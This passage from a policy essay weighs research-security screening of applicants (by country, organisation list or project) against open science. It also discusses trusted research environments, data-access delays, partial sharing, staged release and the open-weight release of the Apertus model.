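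CIFAR's *Research Security* says the organization has a plan and a Research Security Officer, and that anyone can report concerns to the officer. It also says CIFAR has adopted "a host of measures" to balance open research with national security. It doesn't name them, so an applicant can't tell from the statement what would lead to a refusal.

Mitacs (2026), a Canadian funder of research internships, has published a plan that shows what the missing detail could look like. Every applicant declares whether the project aims to advance a listed technology, and each supervisor and intern declares any tie to a listed organisation. Mitacs verifies a sample of the answers. Applicants with a company or other non-academic partner also answer questions about personal data, export controls and who will own the results. Mitacs can then approve the project, refuse it, or ask for a plan to reduce the risk.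 Publishing these questions lets honest applicants sort out problems before they apply, though it might also help dishonest ones prepare.

This kind of screening is harder for CIFAR's Global Scholars, because Canada's rule depends on what a project aims to do and their funding isn't tied to a project. CIFAR (2026) offers each scholar 100,000 Canadian dollars over two years. Applicants may come from any country and stay at their home institutions. The risk in the current round looks modest, since the five programmes recruiting cover subjects such as fungi and social belonging, and none is about AI.

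CIFAR's AI safety grants do have defined projects. Its *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) offered up to 70,000 dollars a year to teams led by social scientists or humanities scholars at Canadian universities. The call's requirements did not include a security declaration. CIFAR may check later, but asking at the start would take little effort and would be particularly useful because CIFAR encouraged these teams to bring in computer scientists.

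### The argument for screening by country

Some officials would go beyond lists of organisations and treat a person's country as a reason for refusal. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some governments use visiting scientists and research partnerships to get technology for their armed forces or for surveillance.
2. Those governments can compel their citizens and organisations to hand over what they learn.
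3. A person's country is therefore a good guide to the risk.
4. An institute can't identify the dangerous individuals by examining people one at a time.
5. Refusing everyone from those countries prevents more harm than it causes.
6. Institutes should therefore refuse them.

Convictions such as Ding's, among other evidence, support the first premise well. The second holds for organisations in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. It is weaker for someone who has lived in Canada for ten years, although a government can still threaten their relatives.

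The third premise can be true but of little use. Suppose 2,000 people apply to an institute, 200 of them from one country. Five applicants would pass secrets to a foreign state, and four of them are among the 200. Applicants from that country are then 36 times as likely to be a danger as the others (4 in 200 against 1 in 1,800). But refusing all 200 would turn away 196 honest people to stop four, and would not stop the fifth. That might be worth it for a weapons laboratory, but hardly for a group that publishes everything.

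The fourth premise is partly right, because a trained spy will have a good cover story. But an institute doesn't need to know who the spy is to limit what each person can take.

The fifth premise has the least evidence behind it. In August 2026 the defence department gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their foreign ties. Its October statement, reposted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, reports more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some involved organisations that weren't on the Section 1286 list, but the statement doesn't give a separate number for those. It also gives no example of technology that a terminated partner had taken. The number of ties universities cut is a poor measure of harm prevented. Research Money's *Canada’s approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration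 and scientific evidence* criticises Canada's approach on similar grounds.

Critics also object that country screening is discriminatory, since it penalises people for something they didn't choose. In practice, suspicion spreads to citizens with foreign names. Scientists who are refused or frightened off take their skills elsewhere, possibly to the country the policy was meant to hold back.

### What the China Initiative did

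The best evidence on these harms comes from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It was meant to counter economic espionage, but many of its academic cases concerned undeclared posts or funding. In 2021, MIT Technology Review compiled a database of 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted, though many cases were still open. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022.

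Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Their paper *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) reports that 72% said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. R&D World reports that, in the same survey, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 86% found it harder to recruit international students than five years earlier. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and the survey measured how many had thought about leaving, not how many left, so it is better evidence of fear than of its effects.

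Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of the NIH's investigations of foreign ties, which began in 2018, using publications from 2010 to 2021 by more than 113,000 US scientists. They compared scientists who had worked with partners in China with those whose partners were in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when papers were weighted by impact. The comparison accounts for anything that affected both groups equally, but it can't fully account for the pandemic, because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries did.

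Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison using CVs and publications. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme, and those who did enrol became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Flynn and colleagues also estimated that anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%. These effects come from years of general tension, including visa restrictions, and nobody can say precisely what share is due to the China Initiative.

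Security agencies reply that the threat is real and mostly hidden. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. Matthew Olsen, who ended the China Initiative a month later, said his review had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception of bias, and he promised closer scrutiny of cases against academics.

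Olsen's reply is reasonable about motives, but a policy can do unintended damage. Wray's figures are harder to assess. They include investigations of all kinds, many of which have nothing to do with universities, and outsiders can't see how they ended. Successful deterrence would also leave little evidence. The harms of the China Initiative are therefore fairly well measured, but judging its benefits mostly requires trusting the agencies.

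### One applicant, screened three ways

Suppose an institute in Canada has an unreleased model on loan and wants to study how the model finds flaws in software. One finalist for a research post is a Chinese citizen who took her doctorate at a university on Canada's list, left four years ago and has worked in Toronto since. She still writes papers with her former supervisor, who works at the listed university. The other finalist is a Canadian who advises a Chinese state-owned company and hasn't mentioned it.

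Screening by country takes a minute and needs no specialist staff, but in this case it would lead the institute to reject her and hire him, even though he poses the greater risk.

If screening is based on a list of organisations, she passes Canada's test as long as her joint papers don't come with a post or support from the university. The NSF's planned policy would bar her from working with the supervisor on an NSF-funded project, because it covers employees of listed organisations. He passes both tests if the company isn't listed. List screening is at least predictable, because she can check the list before applying.

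If the institute screens by project and conduct, it gives both finalists the same narrow access, because a model that finds software flaws is sensitive whoever studies it. They can query the model and read some of its internal calculations, but the company keeps the weights. Both must declare outside work, and the institute checks their answers. A search of company records might reveal his contract, and hiding it would be a good reason to reject him. The institute would ask her to keep the project separate from her work with her supervisor.

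This takes more time and skill than checking a passport. It also doesn't stop anyone from remembering a method and describing it later, perhaps under pressure from a government that could harm their family. If the method alone would be dangerous if leaked, the institute needs government vetting for the whole team or should decline the project.

American policy has been moving the other way. In 2024 the NSF introduced a case-by-case review of risky proposals, and its research security chief, Rebecca Keiser, argued that the country couldn't lead in science while "fixated on achieving zero risk", as Mervis (2026) recalls in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. The July 2026 letter replaced that approach with a ban for listed organisations. The White House budget office has also proposed requiring government approval for nearly all international parts of federally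 funded projects, according to Andrew Read, Pennsylvania State University's head of research. He argued in WPSU's *Penn State head of research alerts faculty to increased federal scrutiny* (2026) for concentrating on high-risk work instead, because reviewing everything would delay harmless collaborations too.

Read's position is better for most AI institutes. Reviewers who must approve every shared dataset on crop yields will have less time for the few projects that involve unreleased models. An institute should rank its projects by what a hostile state could do with them, check the current ties of the people and partners on sensitive projects, and consider nationality only where the law requires it.

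## What security costs open science, and how institutes share safely

People who ask an institute to be open may want any of four things. Open publication means that anyone can read the papers for free. Open data means that anyone can download and reuse the records behind the papers. Open code and weights let outsiders run the institute's programs and models. Open access for people means that researchers can join the work or apply to use its material regardless of where they live or who employs them.

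A security control can restrict one part of research and leave the rest open. A trusted research environment (TRE) keeps patient records inside, but its users can publish their papers and code. The NSF's planned ban on working with listed organisations would exclude some people from projects, but they could still read the papers and download any public data. Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data.

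Funders also treat papers, data, software and models differently. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires free access to peer-reviewed papers and, with exceptions, open data, but only recommends open software and models (*Open Science Horizon Europe quick guide*, 2022). The EU's research agency, REA, adds that grant holders should deposit any tools others need to validate a paper's conclusions (*Open science in Horizon Europe*). Those tools could include a model, but the advice is not clear on this.

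### "As open as possible, as closed as necessary"

The EU's principle for research data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The Council of the European Union adopted it on 27 May 2016 in *The transition towards an Open Science system*. *The transition towards an Open Science system* makes reuse of publicly funded data the default but allows restrictions on grounds including intellectual property, personal data, security, economic competitiveness and "other legitimate interests".

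Because its grounds are so broad, the principle doesn't settle many disputes. In July 2024, when UK Biobank made its cloud platform the default, more than 100 imaging researchers protested that this was unworkable. Both sides could have quoted the principle, since they disagreed about whether the restriction was necessary. The principle could also have justified the downloads that UK Biobank allowed from 2012, because the charity then believed that contracts were enough. Each case depends on what "necessary" means, which the principle doesn't define. The European Commission's *Align and harmonise FAIR and Open data policy* (2018) records an expert group's advice to apply the principle "with genuine best efforts to share", but that advice doesn't define "necessary" either.

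The principle does settle some easier cases. Suppose a hospital team refuses to publish its analysis code because its patients' records are confidential. If the code contains no records and nobody plans to sell it, none of the grounds for withholding it applies and the team should publish it. The principle also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict access. Under Horizon Europe, a project that restricts its data has to explain why in its data management plan. An institute can make the test stricter by ruling out any control when a lighter one would prevent the same loss.

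### When strict rules cause breaches

Overly strict security can also make data less safe, because researchers may work around it. Arenas and colleagues expect technically able researchers to tire of rules that are stricter than the data requires and copy the data to their own, less secure devices. If they are right, making a secure environment easier to use also helps protect the data.

A small calculation shows how an extra rule can backfire. Suppose 1% of an institute's projects move their data to personal machines, where 5% of projects suffer a leak each year. The other 99% stay in the secure environment, where 0.1% do. The average risk per project is

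0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%

The institute then adds a rule that halves the risk inside the environment to 0.05%, but the rule annoys people and one more project in every 100 leaves:

0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.149%

In this example, the rule achieves nothing, and it would do harm if two more projects in every 100 left. The rates are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Existing studies test the steps of the argument separately.

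There is fairly good evidence that burdensome security rules wear people down. *Study: 'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses* (Parker, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 300 full-time American employees. Fatigue was most likely where security requirements interfered with their main job, and many who stopped complying had complied before. The survey covered employees in general, though, and academics have more freedom to ignore instructions.

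Researchers can work outside approved systems. In *The Unknown Unknown* (van Acken, Gadellaa and colleagues, 2023), a study of Dutch higher education, all 11 IT and security experts interviewed had seen "shadow IT", meaning equipment, software or services that staff use without the institution's approval. Ten mentioned software that people had acquired themselves, and nine mentioned unapproved cloud services.

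It is less certain whether they do it to escape strict rules. The Dutch interviewees were security staff, who could only guess at researchers' motives. Gadellaa, who co-wrote the study, points out elsewhere that some researchers have no choice, because they write papers with colleagues at institutions that use different systems. They need a shared workspace rather than looser rules. In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse found another motive in 118 interviews at a multinational company. Some employees cared about security but thought they couldn't follow the official policy, so they devised their own protections. An institute could learn from such people which of its rules don't work.

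The unofficial alternatives are often worse. The Dutch experts most often complained of outdated software, and one described an application that gave anyone who typed the right web address its full list of employees and their addresses. *Shadow IT in Higher Education* (Gomez, 2021) describes a doctor at Columbia University who also developed software and had put patient data on an unauthorised server on the network of New York Presbyterian Hospital. When someone deactivated the server, patients' data became exposed, and the hospital and the university paid $4.8 million in 2014. But Gomez doesn't establish that the doctor used the server because of a burdensome rule.

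Each step in the argument that burdensome rules lead to breaches is plausible, but no study has compared the number of breaches at similar institutes with strict and lenient rules. The UK Biobank case also shows that the argument does not explain every breach. Its platform made downloading easy, the people who advertised the data were not frustrated scholars, and the scientists who posted participants' records on GitHub were not trying to escape a burdensome rule.

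An institute should therefore keep the controls that block a way out and remove steps that add no protection, such as a form that repeats another form. Welpton (2025), in *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024*, suggests where to look. More than 80% of the respondents valued their training in handling confidential data, so they didn't resent security as such. After getting access, they found imports and outputs the most unclear and bureaucratic part, and they were increasingly frustrated by the shortage of computing power. Campus Technology's *Shadow AI Isn't a Threat* (2026), an opinion article about universities' AI tools, similarly argues that nobody needs an unapproved cluster of graphics processors if the approved one is cheaper and faster. Arenas and colleagues also suggest making the wrong route slightly inconvenient, because even a barrier that a determined person could get past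 gives a hurried researcher a moment to reconsider.

### Letting attackers read the design

Arenas and colleagues also tell institutes to assume that adversaries know what data they hold, what they are doing with it and how they secure it. The first two assumptions follow from the duty to publish research. The third is sound because students and contractors leave every year and remember how the system worked, even though an institute can publish every paper and still keep details such as its firewall rules private. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key.

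If attackers may already know the design, publishing it does less harm than it seems to. The Alan Turing Institute releases the code of Data Safe Haven under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt it, according to its *Why use the Data Safe Haven?* A hospital can ask its own specialist to read the code before it sends any scans, and outsiders can report flaws they notice. A small institute also gets a design it couldn't have afforded to develop.

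The objection to publishing the code is that attackers can set up their own copy and practise on it for months without triggering anyone's alarm. Institutes that run the same code share its flaws. When the developers publish a repair, the change shows attackers where to look in copies that nobody has updated. The Turing can't update other organisations' copies because it doesn't manage them. Public code is only safer if competent people read it, and volunteers may not do that for specialised software with few users.

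The objection to publishing the design is strongest for institutes that update slowly, and they would do better to pay for an environment that somebody else maintains. It doesn't justify hiding the design, because an institute can publish its code and still withhold passwords, keys, network addresses and any flaw it hasn't yet repaired. The Turing's published self-assessment is a less clear case, because it revealed that staff were not scanning the running system for known weaknesses. That was useful to data providers but could also help an attacker. An institute with such a gap should probably close it before publishing the score.

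### Waiting, fees and lost results

The best-documented drawback of protecting data is delay. In *The Road to Hell Winds On*, Taylor, Pagel and colleagues (2026) counted what it took to obtain national health records for two studies of congenital heart disease at University College London. The second study, CHAMPION, mostly reused data the team already held for the first, LAUNCHES.

| | LAUNCHES | CHAMPION |
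|---|---|---|
| Documents needed to start | 39 (345 pages) | 44 (445 pages) |
| Regulators | 11 | 12 |
| Submissions, including repeats | 133 | 143 |
| Time until all the requested data arrived | 2.5 years | About 3 years and 4 months |
| Data fees so far | £55,650 | £24,456 |

The CHAMPION team spent 22 months of its wait getting permission to reuse the existing data. It later requested another dataset, which arrived one month before the funding ended.

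Security was not the only cause of this delay. The pandemic slowed approvals, and three of nine data extracts arrived with information missing, which added another 4, 5 and 17 months. A better computer would not have helped much, because the team held the data at its university and spent most of the time getting permission. A TRE that already held the right records could shorten the wait, but Taylor and colleagues note that TREs often lack a particular dataset and allow only questions specified in advance.

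medConfidential takes the opposite view of such procedures: "The rules are what make the research trustworthy." That is a good defence of an ethics review, which might stop a harmful project. It is a poor defence of answering the same question for a dozen bodies in slightly different words. The repetition protects no patient, and it discourages teams from correcting or improving a study once it has started.

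Delays elsewhere vary widely. *Accessing Anonymised Data from Ireland’s Maternal and Newborn Clinical Management System* (2024) gives a typical wait of 6 to 12 months, even for anonymised data. *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe* (2025) describes a trial in which data was requested from holders in several countries. After more than two years, most of the holders had still not made their data available. Many of the British researchers in Welpton's survey believed that getting into a TRE takes more than 12 months. That belief can put people off applying, even though it is an impression rather than a measurement. Welpton recommends that TREs publish how long each stage takes.

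Fewer figures are available on how long outputs wait at the airlock. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* explains that staff have to check every output manually, and that the Office for National Statistics does this for more than 800 projects. The office is testing software that would do some of the checking.

Computing can cost more inside a secure environment too. Imaging researchers who protested to UK Biobank said analysis on its platform cost up to ten times as much as on their own institutions' machines, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroimaging researchers pen statement protesting UK Biobank data access changes*. That figure is the worst case, and the researchers had an interest in a high one. UK Biobank offered exemptions and extra computing credits. The closure in 2026 caused a different problem by stopping everyone's work, including that of researchers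 who had followed the rules.

Restrictions also make results harder to repeat. If a trained model can't be exported from a trusted research environment, a second team could apply to enter the same environment, but few will spend a year on approvals to check someone else's model. Preen and Smith write that the inability to export models "precludes reproducibility", which is slightly too strong.

Even a team with its own code and access to two environments can struggle to replicate a study. *The challenges of replication* (Williams, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes repeating a study of Covid-19 and diabetes. The original used the records of 2.9 million people in Greater Manchester, and the repeat used NHS England's secure data environment, which covers 57 million. The statistical scripts ran unchanged once the new data was in the same format as the old, but getting it into that format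 was the hard part. The national dataset lacked several measurements, such as vitamin D levels. It also lacked so many psychiatric codes that the team gave up its first plan, which was to repeat a study of mental health.

Some of these obstacles came from how the health service collects records, and open data would have had them too. Others came from privacy controls. The Manchester system gave only the month of each death, so the team couldn't tell who had died within 28 days of a positive test, a standard measure in Covid research. The supplier had to calculate this from the exact dates before removing them, and add the result as a new field. This is a good way to handle the conflict, because researchers got the fact they needed without seeing the dates.

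Richer institutes can absorb these costs more easily. Taylor and colleagues recommend a research coordinator, ideally full-time, to keep a study's approvals in order, and a small university may not have the money for one. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* (2026) reports that Statistics Netherlands requires institutions to be accredited and charges for its secure environment. But *A Clinician's Guide to Sharing Data for AI in Ophthalmology* (2024) argues that TREs help researchers whose institutions have little computing power, because they provide machines along with the data. Both points are probably right. With a TRE, owning a supercomputer is no longer an advantage, but being able to pay fees and handle paperwork is. Waiving fees for poorer applicants would cost much less than building them a cluster.

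### Sharing part of the work

An institute that can't publish everything can usually publish something. The options differ mainly in how much of the work another team can check:

| What the institute offers | What another team can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code without data | Read the method and run it on other records | The published numbers |
| Code with synthetic records | Confirm that the code runs | Patterns missing from the synthetic records |
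| Queries | Put new questions to the real data or model | How the system arrived at an answer |
| Staged release | Study a limited version now | The full version, for the time being |
| A reviewer's login | Repeat the analysis on the real data | Evidence that others can inspect for themselves |

Publishing code has the fewest drawbacks and should be routine. Taylor and colleagues expect to have to destroy their linked dataset, after the rules for a shared repository discouraged two organisations that might have looked after it. Their funder instead paid them to publish the code that processes the records, so that another team can rebuild the dataset after getting its own approvals. The main danger is that a code file may contain real records. Collins has warned UK Biobank's users that posting participants' data with their code is a material breach of contract. Teams can lower the risk by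 developing the published version on synthetic records, so that the folder has no real records to upload by mistake.

Letting a reviewer into the environment is the only one of these options that tests the published result itself, and journals and TREs could make it much easier. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* (2026) describes an environment where other researchers can get a project's scripts and data only after a further application. Most approval procedures take longer than the few weeks a journal's reviewer has. A TRE could train and approve a small panel of reviewers in advance, then give one of them read-only access to a copy of the finished project for a few days. For the study of lung scarring, the reviewer could rerun the test on the same scans and report whether the accuracy figures were right. Readers would have to trust the reviewer instead of the team. The permit's closing date would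 have to be late enough for the TRE to keep the workspace until the review was over.

Staged release means widening access in steps, and only when the previous step has gone well. An institute might first answer queries about a model, then give the weights to selected researchers, then publish them. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, and looked for misuse in between. The delay gives testers time, but other people may build an equivalent model meanwhile, as two researchers from Brown University did in August 2019. The weights may also leak while only selected researchers have access, as happened with Meta's first Llama model.

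Staged release is useful only if what is learned at one stage could stop the next. Before the first stage, an institute should write down which findings would make it stop, such as an attack that recovers a patient's diagnosis. Otherwise it is likely to keep to its timetable whatever the testers find.

### Open weights and the case of Apertus

The last step of a staged release cannot be undone, so the dispute over open weights is mainly about whether an institute should ever take it. On 2 September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the training code, versions saved during training and the means to reconstruct the training data. Apertus is therefore fully open, whereas most open-weight models are released without their training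 data.

One reason to publish such a model is that outsiders can check it. Because they know what Apertus was trained on, they can test whether it has memorised a particular document, which they can't do properly with a model whose data is secret. Its developers tried to limit memorisation by leaving a small share of the words out of the training score, and anyone can measure how well that worked. A hospital can also run the model inside its own TRE, and a university without a supercomputer can adapt it to a neglected language. A scientist who has downloaded Apertus can repeat an experiment in ten years' time, because nobody can withdraw the model. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill can lose access, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in September 2026.

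The case against publishing a model's weights also starts from the fact that nobody can withdraw them. Anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals, and if someone finds a dangerous ability a year after publication, the institute can correct only its own copy. Apertus has a smaller version of this problem. Its developers offer a file that filters personal data out of the model's answers, based on people's requests for deletion, and advise users to download a new version every six months. A careful hospital will do so, but the developers can't force someone who wants the data to use the filter. An institute also probably has fewer people than a large company to test a model before release.

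The two sides disagree mostly about what a published model adds to those already available. Publishing Apertus was the right decision. It gave researchers a large model whose training they could examine from start to finish, and it added almost nothing for criminals, who could already download stronger models from American and Chinese companies.

But if every developer uses that comparison to justify publishing a model only slightly more capable than the last one, the models that anyone can download may become dangerous through small steps that each looked harmless. An institute should therefore also set a fixed limit in advance that applies whatever others have released. For example, it could decide not to publish any model that can break into a well-defended network without help.

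The comparison also doesn't help with a model trained on confidential records. Such a model may have memorised details about patients that no other public model contains, so the institute has to rely on privacy tests and on the permission it obtained. If either is in doubt, it can publish the code and a model trained on public data, and keep the weights trained on patient records in-house.
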